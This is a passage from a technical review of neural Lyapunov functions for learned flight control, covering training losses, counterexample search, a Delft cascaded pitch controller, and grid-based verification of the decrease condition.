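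If V is trainable, this formula also allows training to reduce the loss by shrinking the set instead of improving the policy. At x = 0.94 and k = 0.8, the hinge is 0.477 but ρ − V is only 0.016, so the minimum is ρ − V, whose gradient does not involve the policy. The quickest way to remove the loss is to raise V at this state until the state lies outside the set. Repeating this at other failing states can shrink the set until it is almost empty and the loss is almost zero.

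So the loss needs a companion that pulls the set outwards. Yang and colleagues pick candidate states that the controller should be able to handle and add

the sum of max(0, V(candidate)/ρ − 1)

which is positive whenever a candidate lies outside. Suppose V = px² with p trainable and ρ fixed at 0.9. A candidate at x = 0.9 keeps p below 1.11, so the set always reaches at least 0.9. A candidate at x = 1.2 would push p down to 0.625 and stretch the set to 1.2, which brings the impossible requirement back. The candidates have to be chosen with some idea of what the actuators can do. Yang and colleagues also start with a small box and enlarge it during training, and they tie ρ to the lowest value of V on the edge of the box, so multiplying V by a constant does not change the set.

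For a planar quadrotor that senses its surroundings with a lidar, the search during training always found counterexamples when the loss required a decrease throughout the box. With the sublevel-set loss, the search soon stopped finding any, and a verifier later confirmed the result.

### The learner and the counterexample search

The whole-box loss goes back to Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, first presented at a conference in 2019. They trained V and the controller together in continuous time on a loss they named the Lyapunov risk:

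the average over sampled states of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x))] + V(0)²

The loss has three terms, which penalise a negative V, a rising V and a nonzero V at the equilibrium. It is zero for every true Lyapunov function, but also for the function that is zero everywhere, because it doesn't require V to be positive or to decrease by any margin.

Their procedure alternates between two programs, a learner and a falsifier. The learner uses the sampled states to adjust V and the controller by gradient descent. The falsifier then searches the whole region, apart from a tiny ball around the equilibrium, for states where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0. If it finds any, it adds them to the training states and the learner resumes. These counterexamples make good training data because they come from places that random sampling missed. If the falsifier reports that none exist, the conditions hold throughout the region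 searched, because its solver, dReal, may report false violations but never misses a real one.

Chang and colleagues started the controller from a linear-quadratic regulator because random starting values rarely led to a good controller, though V could start at random. The controller was "almost always linear in practice", so the neural network mostly represented V. To enlarge the region of attraction, they added the average of ‖x‖ − αV(x) to the loss. Since ‖x‖ doesn't depend on the weights, minimizing the term as printed only favors larger values of V, which also works against the all-zero solution.

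They tested the method on a pendulum, a path-following vehicle, a two-link balancing robot and the Caltech ducted fan, a six-state model of a landing aircraft in hover. They report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than the regulator's. Learning took from 13 times as long as falsification on the two-link robot to about 180 times as long on the vehicle. They slightly relaxed the conditions for the ducted fan and the balancing robots to avoid numerical problems in the solver, so the ducted fan, the example closest to an aircraft, does not have the full proof.

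Yang and colleagues later pointed to errors and reproducibility problems in this work for systems with more than two state variables. Their method keeps the alternation but makes V positive by construction, so the loss needs no term for its sign. The required decrease is a fixed fraction of V. To find counterexamples, they start from random states, move each one in the direction that increases the loss, and return it to the box whenever it leaves. This search is fast enough to produce large batches on a graphics processor, but it can miss violations, so they run a slower verifier once after training.

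### Learning the decrease from flight data alone

Both methods need equations of motion. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, set out to manage without. Their Lyapunov critic L(x, u) takes the state and the command, and its output is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. They train it to match either the discounted future cost or the total cost over the next N steps. The policy then has to satisfy a single constraint, averaged over stored data:

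average of [L(x', π(x')) − L(x, u) + α₃c] ≤ 0

Here π(x') is the command the current policy would give at the next state, c is the step cost, and α₃ is a small positive constant. A learned multiplier sets the weight of the decrease term. The gradient passes only through π(x'), because if it also passed through the command at the current state, the minus sign would train the policy to raise L there.

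The following argument supports replacing the condition at every state with one average. Over a long flight, the changes in L add up to its final value minus its initial value. Since L cannot go below zero, it can fall by at most its initial value, so any average decrease per step must shrink toward zero as the flight gets longer. If the average change is also at most −α₃ times the average cost, the average cost must tend to zero.

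The argument holds only for flights of unlimited length. On a finite batch, the average change in V can be negative even when V increases at some states. Suppose a policy takes x = 1 to 0.5 but x = 0.1 to 0.12. With V = x², the changes are −0.75 and +0.0044, so the average is −0.37, even though the policy moves the system away from the equilibrium at x = 0.1.

Han and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and gene networks. It converged in all ten training runs on each task, whereas soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without the constraint, sometimes failed on the gene networks. The trained policies were also more robust to changed parameters and pushes. On a cart balancing a pole, a shorter horizon N for the critic made the pole harder to knock over. These experiments don't test the guarantee, which concerns infinite data.

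Six years later, the same group conceded that point. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, offer a theorem for M flights of T steps each, in which the probability of stability rises with both numbers. As printed, its conditions contradict each other. The theorem needs

T^(1−s) ≥ (α₂ + α₃)C/ε

where ε is the average decrease seen in the data, α₂C is the largest value V can take, and s, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the distribution of states settles. But V starts no higher than α₂C and cannot go below zero, so over T steps ε is at most α₂C/T. Substituting this gives T^(1−s) > T, which is false for every flight of one step or more. The paper's gradient formula is more useful. Because the changes in V add up to the final value minus the initial one, the averaged decrease trains the policy on the ordinary sum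 of costs plus V at the end of the flight. Averaging over whole flights thus turns the decrease condition back into something close to plain cost minimisation.

Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, took a different route. They argued that stability is a property of the system and should not depend on the choice of reward. Their V is a separate network with random starting weights, and they train it on the Lyapunov risk, estimating V̇ from consecutive measurements as (V(x') − V(x))/Δt. The policy learns by a policy-gradient method, proximal policy optimisation. This method scores each command by its advantage, meaning how much better it did than the policy's average from that state. Chang and Gao replace the advantage with

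(1 − β) × advantage + β × min(0, −(V(x') − V(x))/Δt)

The second term is again a hinge, which lowers the score of a command that made V rise and leaves other scores unchanged. In experiments, adjusting β as a learned multiplier made little difference.

Chang and Gao's main test was a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables and four rotor speeds as commands. Their method learned to follow a horizontal path, while the 2020 method of Han and colleagues failed to produce a working controller. Both methods succeeded on a pendulum. On a car-like vehicle, all the methods tracked the training path, but Chang and Gao found that theirs also did well on a path not used in training.

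Their check relies on a theorem about "almost Lyapunov" functions, which allows small pockets of states where V falls too slowly or even rises. If V falls fast enough everywhere around a pocket, and the pocket is small enough, the state passes through before V can gain much. The motion then ends up near a low sublevel set, though it need not reach the equilibrium. This result becomes looser as the nth root of the pocket's volume grows, where n is the number of state variables. For a quadrotor with n = 12, a pocket with a volume of 10⁻¹² still contributes 0.1, and a grid with just ten points per variable has 10¹² cells. The check is practical for the two-state pendulum, but for the quadrotor the simulated flights are more convincing than the claim about the region around them.

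Later work mostly tried to make better use of flight data. Chang and Gao's V must be relearned from fresh flights whenever the policy changes, because the old flights come from a different closed loop. In *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, Gill and Constantiescu (2025) keep old flights usable by giving V the command as a second input, as Han and colleagues had done, and recomputing the next command with the current policy. On a pendulum, their V violated the decrease condition at fewer states along simulated runs than either earlier method. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025) instead argue in *MSACL* that a loss on single steps makes the policy short-sighted, so they train on stretches of several steps.

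### Signs that the loss is failing

Training can drive the loss to zero by flattening V instead of fixing the policy. Let V = px² in the one-state example and train p along with k. At k = 0.8 and x = 1 the loss is 0.54p, so lowering p reduces it even if k stays the same. If the program updated only p, with a step size of 0.1, p would go from 1 to zero in 19 updates while the state still grew by 20% per step. An engineer can detect this by recording V(x)/‖x‖² alongside the loss and checking whether the ratio falls toward zero.

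Zhang and colleagues add a penalty when V drops below α₁‖x‖² or exceeds α₂‖x‖². Whether this keeps V from flattening depends on the penalty's weight. With a weight of 1, the penalty pushes p up with a slope of 1 once p is below α₁, which is enough to overcome the hinge's downward slope of 0.54. For an untrained policy with k = 0, the hinge's downward slope is 3.1, so V still flattens. Building a minimum such as β‖x‖² into the formula for V is safer, since training cannot remove it.

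Gill and Constantiescu instead require V to fall by a fixed amount μ per unit of time, which a flat function cannot do. But V is already at its minimum at the equilibrium, so the loss there is always at least μ. For example, if V = x² must fall by 0.01 per step, no state closer to zero than 0.1 can meet the condition. They therefore include μ in training but leave it out when testing the condition. A policy can satisfy a margin proportional to V all the way to the equilibrium, but a V that is zero everywhere also satisfies it.

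When the loss levels off above zero, the location of the failing states helps identify the cause. If they lie at the edge of the training region, where the control surface is at its limit, the region is probably too large. A learned multiplier makes this case worse. At x = 1.5 with |u| ≤ 1, the violation never drops below 1.975, so with a step of 0.1 the multiplier grows by about 0.2 at every update, and its term eventually dominates the loss. If the failing states are spread throughout the region, the weight may be too small, as in the first row of the table of weights, or another loss may conflict with the decrease condition.

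Some of these conflicts have no solution at any weight. For example, an aircraft may have to fly away from its target to get around an obstacle, which makes a V based on distance to the target rise. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) trains with safety and stability constraints and adds a backup controller for when the policy cannot satisfy both.

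Training can also fail from the start because the first policy is unstable. No true Lyapunov function exists along a diverging flight, so fitting V to such data gives V the wrong shape. In *A Fast Initialization Method for Neural Network Controllers*, Ke, Tian and colleagues (2025) observe that Lyapunov-based methods generally need a stable initial policy, and they obtain one without a decrease loss. For each state in a region, they use the equations of motion to find a command that makes a chosen V fall at a set rate, then train the network to reproduce those commands. In the one-state example, one would label each x with a command such as u = −2x and fit a curve.

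Ke and colleagues used the method on a multicopter that intercepts a target seen by its camera. V is half the squared distance of the target from the image centre, and the chosen rate would halve that distance every 0.35 s. The policy commands only velocities, so V does not cover the multicopter's tilting and turning. In the flight experiment, the multicopter reached a final speed of 15 m/s. They describe the result as a usable policy of at least mediocre performance, to be improved afterwards by reinforcement learning or by training with a Lyapunov function.

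## A full example: an online-learning pitch controller from Delft

Unlike Ke and colleagues, who start from a policy that already works, Yifei Li and Erik-Jan van Kampen of Delft University of Technology start from random weights and let the networks learn while the simulated vehicle flies. They built the controller and made its commands smoother in *Improving Action Smoothness for a Cascaded Online Learning Flight Control System* (Li and van Kampen, July 2025). In October they added a decrease loss in the Lyapunov-guided paper that supplied the pitch model.

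### The airframe and the task

The vehicle is effectively a missile, though it isn't called one, and its coefficients come from a 1995 paper on missile autopilots by Hull, Schumacher and Qu. It is 23 cm across and flies at roughly three times the speed of sound. The controller has to make the angle of attack follow the 10° sine wave, and it gives 10,000 commands in each 10 s period.

The simulation results suggest that the disputed sign in the pitching moment should be plus, as Shamma and Cloutier give it. Holding α at 10° takes a surface deflection of about −10.9° with the printed equations and −5.9° with Shamma and Cloutier's 1993 version. In the 2026 version of the companion paper on action increments, Li and van Kampen report that the trained controllers follow the 10° sine wave with deflections inside ±6°. With the printed sign, 6° of deflection could hold α at only about 7°.

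So the simulated airframe is probably unstable near α = 0, and the minus sign is probably a misprint. If so, a small deviation would double in about 0.45 s with Delft's own moment factor. Beyond about 2.7°, though, the moment pushes the nose back, so with the surface at zero the vehicle would settle near +2.7° or −2.7°, which gives an untrained controller some room for error.

### Why there are two agents

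In the companion paper, Li and van Kampen tried a single network that maps the angle-of-attack error directly to a surface deflection, but it failed to track the sine wave.

The surface affects the angle of attack mostly through the pitch rate. This indirect effect starts at zero and takes about 18 steps to exceed the tiny direct effect. With a discount factor of 0.6, a cost 18 steps ahead has a weight of 0.0001, so the critic's estimate barely reflects the surface's main effect.

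The solution is a cascade of two agents, each with its own actor and critic. The higher-level agent uses the angle of attack to set a pitch-rate target, q_ref, and the lower-level agent moves the surface to reach that target. Each agent now controls a variable that responds quickly to its output.

| | Higher-level agent | Lower-level agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error | e_α = α − α_ref | e_q = q − q_ref |
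| Actor's inputs | e_α, α, δ | e_q, q, α |
| Actor's output | pitch-rate target, up to ±20° per second | surface deflection, up to ±20° |
| Critic's inputs | α, e_α | q, e_q |
| Step cost | e_α² + 0.000005q² | e_q² + 0.00001δ² |
| Weight λ on the decrease loss | 500 | 0.1 |

The step costs are the same as the July controller's. Its networks each have one hidden layer of seven neurons, so each actor has 28 weights, not counting any biases.

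Li and van Kampen give another reason for the cascade: the surface has a non-minimum-phase effect on α, meaning that α first moves in the wrong direction. This effect doesn't appear in their equations, where a positive deflection lowers α directly and also lowers the pitch rate, which lowers α further. (Missiles steered by tail fins do have this problem when the controlled quantity is sideways acceleration.) The delay alone is still enough to justify using two agents.

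### One millisecond of learning

The learning method is incremental-model heuristic dynamic programming. "Heuristic dynamic programming" is an older name for training an actor against a critic's estimate of future cost. The incremental model is a pair of linear equations:

Δα' = F₁Δα + G₁Δq

Δq' = F₂Δq + G₂Δδ

Here Δ means the change since the previous step, and a prime means one step later. The program estimates the four coefficients in flight. According to the printed equations, G₁ should be 0.001, because a pitch rate of 1° per second changes α by 0.001° in one step. G₂ should be −0.0134.

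In each step of 0.001 s, the program does the following:

1. It measures α and q and refits the coefficients.
2. It predicts the next state with the incremental model.
3. It trains each critic until the consistency requirement roughly holds at the predicted state.
4. It moves each actor's weights in the direction that lowers the step cost plus the discounted estimate.
5. It sends the new deflection to the actuator.

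The July settings allow three rounds of training per step and up to 50 updates per network in each round. For two actors and two critics, that is up to 600 updates every millisecond. Unlike a simulation, a flight computer would have to finish them within that millisecond.

The companion paper does the refitting with recursive least squares, a running fit that gives older data less weight. Its forgetting factor is 0.9, so a measurement from ten steps ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. The coefficients settle within about 3 s. Until then, even the signs of G₁ and G₂ can be wrong, which can make the actor's updates wrong too. The companion paper's program shakes the surface by a few tenths of a degree so that the data vary enough for the fit, and fades the shaking out over 10 s.

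The pitch-rate model has no term for the angle of attack, α, although α drives the pitching moment. The omission hardly matters over one step, because at the speeds of the sine wave it is equivalent to less than a hundredth of a degree of surface movement. The 2026 version adds the term.

The higher-level agent makes a stronger simplification. Its gradient treats the pitch-rate target as the pitch rate itself, so raising the target by 1° per second changes α by G₁ in the same step. In reality, the lower-level agent must first act on the new target, and the actuator then takes about 5 ms to respond before the pitch rate starts to change. The program therefore evaluates V at a predicted next state that assumes the vehicle reaches the target pitch rate instantly.

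### The critic as a Lyapunov candidate

Li and van Kampen use each agent's critic as its Lyapunov candidate. The discount factor is 0.6 at 0.001 s steps, so the theorems on discounted critics don't justify this choice. It is also unclear whether the critics are positive.

The July critics take the absolute value of the network's output, which Li and van Kampen say ensures positive definiteness, the first of Lyapunov's two conditions. An absolute value is never negative, but it can be zero away from the equilibrium, which positive definiteness rules out. The companion paper's formulas have no bias terms, and the output g of a tanh network without biases satisfies g(−x) = −g(x). Halfway around any circle about the origin, g therefore reaches minus its starting value, so it must pass through zero somewhere on the way, and V = |g| is zero there too. At best, these zeros occur where the tracking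 error is zero, which makes V a measure of the error alone. Adding biases removes the symmetry, but then V is generally not zero at the equilibrium.

Neither critic covers the whole vehicle, either. The higher-level critic has no pitch-rate error among its inputs, but a pitch-rate error pushes the angle of attack off target. Suppose ė_α = −2e_α + e_q, and the lower-level agent is reducing e_q. At e_α = 0.1° and e_q = 1° per second, the angle-of-attack error grows at 0.8° per second, so e_α² rises even though both loops are working correctly. A stability proof for a cascade usually combines the two loops' Lyapunov functions, for example as a weighted sum, and shows that the combination decreases, but Li and van Kampen train and plot the two critics separately.

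### From the decrease condition to the loss

The derivation starts from the decrease condition at every state, but the program can evaluate it only at grid points, and only with a predicted next state. Call the nearest grid point x̄ and the state that the model predicts from it x̂'. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

V(x') − V(x) ≤ V(x̂') − V(x̄) + L(d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ is the distance between the true and predicted next states, and d₂ is the distance from x to the grid point. The last term is an error margin, an idea that Li and van Kampen take from a 2017 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues. If the right-hand side is negative at every grid point, V really does fall at all the states in between. This part of the argument is sound.

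The next steps do not prove that V decreases, because they use absolute values and so lose the sign of the change. Suppose V falls by 0.3 at a grid point and the margin is 0.1. By the inequality above, V falls by at least 0.2 at every nearby state. A bound on absolute values shows only that V changes by no more than 0.4, which would also be true if V rose by 0.4.

The training loss goes back to the signed difference, without the margin, so it at least pushes V in the right direction. The margin could still be used afterwards to test whether the right-hand side is negative at every grid point. Li and van Kampen report no such test, and at 1,000 steps per second it would take a lot of computation. For example, if V = 2.5e² and an error of 1° shrinks at a rate of 2 per second, V falls by only 0.01 per step. The slope of V there is 5 per degree, so d₁ + d₂ has to stay below 0.002° for the margin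 to be smaller than the decrease. Even with a perfect model, this requires a grid spacing of about 0.002°, which means 400 million points to cover ±20° in two variables.

Only the multiplier could then enforce the condition, and a multiplier set by hand cannot grow when V falls too slowly. The program also does not reject updates after which V rises.

### The new term as a heavier weight on future cost

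The actor's original loss already contains V at the predicted next state. With the new term it becomes

c + γV(x̂') + λV(x̂') = c + (γ + λ)V(x̂')

The decrease loss therefore puts more weight on the future cost V, which the actor was already minimising, and adds no new kind of information. The weight rises from 0.6 to 0.7 for the lower-level agent and from 0.6 to 500.6 for the higher-level agent.

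The original term uses a target critic, a copy of the critic that can lag behind it to keep training steady. At each update, the copy's weights become τ times the critic's weights plus (1 − τ) times the copy's old weights. The July controller has τ = 1, so the copy is identical to the critic and the two terms merge exactly. With the companion paper's τ of 0.9, they would merge almost exactly. The gradient formula in the October appendix still multiplies the critic's slope by γ alone. Including the new term changes only that factor, to γ + λ.

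This is different from raising the discount factor, because the critic still learns with γ = 0.6. The one-state system x' = 2x + u shows what the reweighting can do. At γ = 0.3 the optimal policy lets the state grow by 8% per step. Now give the actor an extra λV, keep the critic at γ = 0.3, and let the two settle:

| λ | Actor's weight on V | Command u | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.92x | 1.08x |
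| 0.04 | 0.34 | −0.98x | 1.02x |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.07x | 0.93x |
| 500 | 500.3 | −2.00x | 0.0008x |

Any λ above 0.05 stabilises the loop, so the term can be useful in offsetting some of the harm done by discounting. Raising γ to 0.4 for both the actor and the critic would help slightly more, giving a next state of 0.87x. At λ = 0.04, V increases at every step even though the program includes a "decrease loss".

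For the Delft controller the effect should be smaller still, because the critic looks such a short way ahead. Tracking errors hardly change in two or three milliseconds, so an exact critic is close to

e²(1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 2.5e²

The lower-level actor's loss then goes from e² + 0.6 × 2.5e² = 2.5e² to e² + 0.7 × 2.5e² = 2.75e², which is the same function scaled up by 10%. The higher-level actor's loss goes from 2.5e² to about 1,250e². For each actor, both versions of the loss are lowest at zero error and push the actor in the same direction.

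The size of this term matters only relative to the rest of the loss, mainly the penalty on jumpy commands that Li and van Kampen added in July. Setting λ to 500 is therefore roughly the same as dividing that penalty's weight by 500 and multiplying the actor's learning rate by 500. If the October controller kept the July optimiser, Adam, the learning-rate effect largely disappears, because Adam scales each update by the gradient's recent size.

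A heavy weight on V also makes the actor more sensitive to the critic's mistakes. Suppose the critic's lowest point is at an error of 0.1° instead of zero. With a weight of 0.6, the actor settles at an error of 0.06°, because the step cost pulls it back towards zero. With a weight of 500.6, it settles at 0.0999°.

### What the simulations found

Li and van Kampen compare each agent with and without the new loss. For the higher-level agent, the tracking error converges slightly better between 5 and 10 s when λ is 500, but V still rises early in learning. In their conclusion they call the improvement in V's decrease "marginal" and offer two explanations.

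One possible explanation is that the smoothness penalty works against the decrease loss, because a quick correction requires a sudden change in command. This is plausible for a modest λ but less so at λ = 500, unless the smoothness penalty was already dominant or Li and van Kampen raised it too.

They also point out that the gradient of V becomes very small as the error approaches zero, so changing the weight has little effect there. But this is true of any function that is smooth at its minimum, including the squared error, so it explains why progress near zero is slow rather than why the new term adds so little. The reweighting explains that more simply, because the actor was already minimising nearly the same function. They warn that too much weight can push the policy past its optimum and increase the loss, as one would expect when an actor follows an imperfect critic too closely.

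The early rise in V is hard to interpret because the function V is changing. The plotted increment is the critic's output at one step minus its output at the previous step, and the program retrains the critic in between. Suppose V = pe², and p goes from 1 to 2 as the critic learns while the error e falls from 1° to 0.8°. V then rises from 1 to 1.28 although the tracking has improved. The moving reference also causes rises in V, even after learning has finished.

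The lower-level agent seems to do better with the new loss. With λ at 0.1, its pitch-rate error between 20 and 40 s is smaller and smoother. But the two runs had different pitch-rate targets, because the higher-level agent in each run was also learning and set its own. Between 6 and 8 s, the controller without the new loss had the higher target and moved its control surface further, yet V peaked higher in the run with the new loss. Li and van Kampen acknowledge the problem and recommend using the same pitch-rate reference in future comparisons.

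The two runs also have different critics, so their values of V are not directly comparable. Scoring both runs with one fixed function, such as e_q², would be fairer. The new loss should change the lower-level actor's objective by only about 10%. A visible improvement from such a small change could be real, or it could come from the different targets.

Repeated runs would help to tell, but Li and van Kampen report none for this comparison. They also do not test the controller with gusts, sensor noise or a changed airframe, and they do not count how often V rose with and without the loss.

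### How much a small change in settings can do

The group's other results make the lack of repeats more worrying. In July, Li and van Kampen ran the controller for 40 s without a smoothness penalty. It tracked the sine wave at first, then oscillated and diverged. The actor had learned to answer small errors with very large commands. This drove its tanh output into the flat part of the curve, where the gradient almost vanishes, so training could no longer correct the actor. With the penalty, the same controller tracked the reference throughout. The effect of the decrease loss is small compared with the effect of this penalty.

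The smoothness penalty left some fast, small oscillations in the pitch-rate target. A low-pass filter between the two agents removed most of them but added a short delay.

In the 2026 version of the companion paper, Li and van Kampen let the program adjust the smoothness multiplier automatically. The multiplier grows while commands change by more than a set amount per step and shrinks otherwise. This is the mechanism that the October decrease loss lacks, but the companion paper applies it to smoothness and has no decrease loss. The method turned out to be very sensitive to how fast the lower-level multiplier adapts:

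| Update rate of the multiplier | Mean tracking error in later tests |
|---|---|
| 0.0044 | 0.147° |
| 0.00448 | 0.277° |
| 0.0045 | 0.047° |

All three controllers started from the same random weights. The setting differs by less than half a percent between the last two rows, yet the error changes almost sixfold. The middle controller's multiplier kept growing after 15 s, until the penalty made the lower-level agent too sluggish to follow the commands. Because such a small change in the setting can affect the error this much, comparing one run with the decrease loss to one without it isn't enough to tell which is better.

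These later tests were broader than the October ones. Li and van Kampen froze the weights after 40 s of learning, changed the aerodynamic coefficients by up to 30%, and had the controllers follow a series of constant angles instead of the sine wave. All the controllers tracked the commands in the seven cases shown. The state measurements were still noise-free, and the model still had only pitch motion.

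This work includes no comparable follow-up on the decrease loss itself. The October paper is called a "chapter" in its own conclusion, which suggests it was written for a thesis. The companion paper cites code and data for chapter 3 of Li's thesis, released in August 2026, but these are for the smoothed controller.

A different online-learning controller has flown on a real aircraft. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* describes a test on an aircraft in CS-25, the European certification category for large aeroplanes, and calls it the first of its kind for that category. The controller learned in flight to control the aircraft's rotation rates. It also fits an incremental model as it flies, but it minimises a quadratic cost, so its success is not evidence for the decrease loss.

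## Checking the decrease over time

After training, an engineer can freeze the policy and the Lyapunov function V, then check whether V decreases over time. The checks range from a plot of one flight to a grid that covers a whole region, and a pass means something different for each.

### One flight, many samples, a search

The simplest check, used by Li and van Kampen, is to plot V and its change at each step along a simulated flight. If V is frozen and there is no noise, a single rise proves that the decrease condition fails, while a falling curve shows only that V decreased at the states on that path. The ratio V(x')/V(x) is easier to read than the difference, because the difference shrinks towards zero near the equilibrium even when the loop converges at a constant rate.

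Take x' = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and V = x², and let the policy be u = −1.5x, clipped at ±1. Suppose the engineer samples only states with |x| ≤ 0.5. The command there never exceeds 0.75, so the clipping never acts. Every step halves the state, and V falls by 75%. More flights from this range would give the same result, because none of them ever leaves it. The trouble starts at |x| = 1:

| Start | Next state | V(x')/V(x) | State after 10 steps |
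|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 52 |

Flights also unevenly sample the states they visit. On the flight from 0.5, 16 of the first 20 states lie within 0.032 of the equilibrium.

Sampling states at random from a chosen region avoids this unevenness and estimates the share of states that fail. That share depends heavily on the region. For this policy, it is 0% for |x| ≤ 0.5, about 5% for |x| ≤ 1.05 and 33% for |x| ≤ 1.5. Even when no sampled state fails, the states between the samples remain unchecked, although statistics can give a likely upper bound on the share of them that fail.

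An engineer can also run a counterexample search like that of Yang and colleagues on the finished policy, this time moving each random start in the direction that raises V(x') − V(x). In the region |x| ≤ 1.05, any start with |x| above 2/3 moves outwards to the edge, where V rises by 0.11. Starts closer in move to x = 0 and stop there, so the search can miss a violation. As a result, 37% of starts reach a failure, although failing states make up only 5% of the region. The search has to follow the signed change V(x') − V(x) because the hinge loss is constant wherever V falls by the required amount, which leaves no gradient to follow there.

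### A grid that covers the states in between

Checking the decrease at a finite grid of points can establish it across a whole region if V and the closed loop change slowly enough between points. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) derives the margin by which V must decrease at each point. It uses the Lipschitz constants L_v for V, L_π for the policy and L_f for the equations of motion, where a Lipschitz constant is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences along each axis, and every state in the region is within τ of its nearest grid point.

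Compare a state with that grid point:

- V at the two states differs by at most L_v·τ.
- The two commands differ by at most L_π·τ, so state and command together differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ.
- The two next states therefore differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V at those next states by at most L_v·L_f(L_π + 1)τ.

Adding the two differences in V gives the margin L·τ, with

L = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

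If V falls by more than L·τ at a grid point, it also falls at every state within τ of that point.

The next state is usually predicted by a model, and the possible prediction error adds a second term to the required decrease. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted next state and an uncertainty σ. With high probability, the true next state is within βσ of the prediction, where β is a constant that sets the confidence level. The required decrease is then L·τ + L_v·βσ.

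With all three constants equal to 1, L is 3. On a two-axis grid with points 0.01 apart, a state is at most 0.005 from the nearest grid point along each axis, so τ is 0.01. V must therefore fall by more than 0.03 at every grid point. A model error of up to 0.002 would raise this threshold to 0.032.

As with the Delft controller, short time steps make such a fall hard to reach. In the linearised pitch model, V = 3.56α² − αq + 1.16q² falls at a rate of 1 per second wherever α² + q² = 1. At 1,000 steps per second, that is 0.001 per step, a thirtieth of the required fall. The real constants are even less favourable. V can change by about 7.2 per unit of distance, so L is about 14.4 even with the control surface fixed, and τ would have to be below 0.00007.

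The margin is so large because the argument bounds V at the present state and V at the next state separately, although the states are only a millisecond apart and the two values vary by almost the same amount. Bounding the change in V directly gives a much smaller margin. V changes by about −0.001(α² + q²) per step, and this quantity varies by at most 0.002 per unit of distance, compared with 14.4 for the separate bounds. With a neural policy in the loop, however, finding such a bound requires a large computation, close to what a verifier does.

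The number of grid points is the other obstacle. The figures in the table are based on a range of −1 to 1 on each axis, divided into 100 cells with a point at the centre of each, and a computer that checks a million points per second.

| States | Grid points | Time to check | τ | Required fall if all constants are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 s | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 12 days | 0.06 | 0.18 |
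| 12 | 10²⁴ | 32 billion years | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The required decrease in V also grows with the number of axes, because the corner of a cell is then farther from its centre. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest an adaptive grid, with small cells only where V falls slowly. They also point out that the check does not have to run in real time, since the aircraft can keep flying on a policy that has passed while the computer checks the next one.

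The experiment used a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. In each round, the program trained a neural policy, found the largest sublevel set in which every grid point passed the decrease check, and took its next measurement inside that set. After 50 measurements, the certified set had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning.

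The experiment's guarantee is weaker than the theorem's. Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical value of β too conservative and fixed it at 2, so the stated confidence applies to each state separately and not to the whole region at once. They also used the critic as V, although their argument that a critic is a Lyapunov function leaves out the discount factor. This omission is less serious because a candidate that fails to decrease would fail the grid check.

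### The hole around the equilibrium

A grid of this kind cannot certify the states closest to the equilibrium, because the check requires V to decrease by a fixed margin, such as Gill and Constantiescu's μ, and V is too close to its minimum there to decrease by that much.

In the clipped one-state example, the constants for |x| ≤ 1 are L_v = 2, L_f = 2 and L_π = 1.5, so L = 12. With τ = 0.01, V must fall by 0.12 at a grid point for that point to pass. V falls by 0.75x² near the equilibrium, so grid points pass only between |x| = 0.4 and 0.933, slightly short of the true limit of 1. With a grid ten times finer, they pass from 0.126 to 0.994. The width of the failing region around the equilibrium shrinks only with the square root of the grid spacing.

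Linear analysis can fill the hole near the equilibrium. The clipping does not act below |x| = 2/3, so the loop there is exactly x' = 0.5x, and V falls at every state except zero. This result overlaps with the earlier one, and together they cover every state up to |x| = 0.933. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead assume that their initial policy already stabilises the system near the equilibrium.

If the decrease isn't established inside the hole by other means, the best available guarantee is ultimate boundedness, and the bound is larger than the hole because a state inside may leave again. The constants in the example allow the distance between neighbouring states to grow by a factor of 5 per step. A state at the edge of the smaller hole, 0.126, could therefore reach 0.63, from where the decrease in V would bring it back. With the coarser grid, a state at the edge of the hole, 0.4, could reach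 2, which is outside the certified region, so that grid alone gives no guarantee.

Trained policies often settle near the target rather than exactly on it, so Long and colleagues exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from both training and testing. Its radius is 0.05 for their pendulum and 0.5 for a cart that balances a pole. The second radius is large enough that a cart parked half a metre from its target would go undetected.

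### Noise, and motion between samples

Sensor noise can hide the change in V over a single step. In the pitch model at α = 1° and q = 0, V truly falls by 0.001 per step, but a typical random error of 0.01° in each measurement of α causes an error of about 0.10 in the measured change. The recorded V would rise at 49.6% of steps even though the airframe is settling. Over half a second, V falls by about 0.6, which is much larger than the error. In recorded flight data, comparing V across a longer interval is therefore much more useful than comparing it across a single step.

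Gusts are different because they move the aircraft itself. With a zero-mean random disturbance w of standard deviation 0.1, the settled loop becomes x' = 0.5x + w, and the expected value of V = x² at the next step is 0.25x² + 0.01. This is below x² only if |x| is above 0.115. Closer to zero, V rises on average. No policy could prevent this very near zero, since even a command that cancelled the whole deviation would leave an expected V of 0.01.

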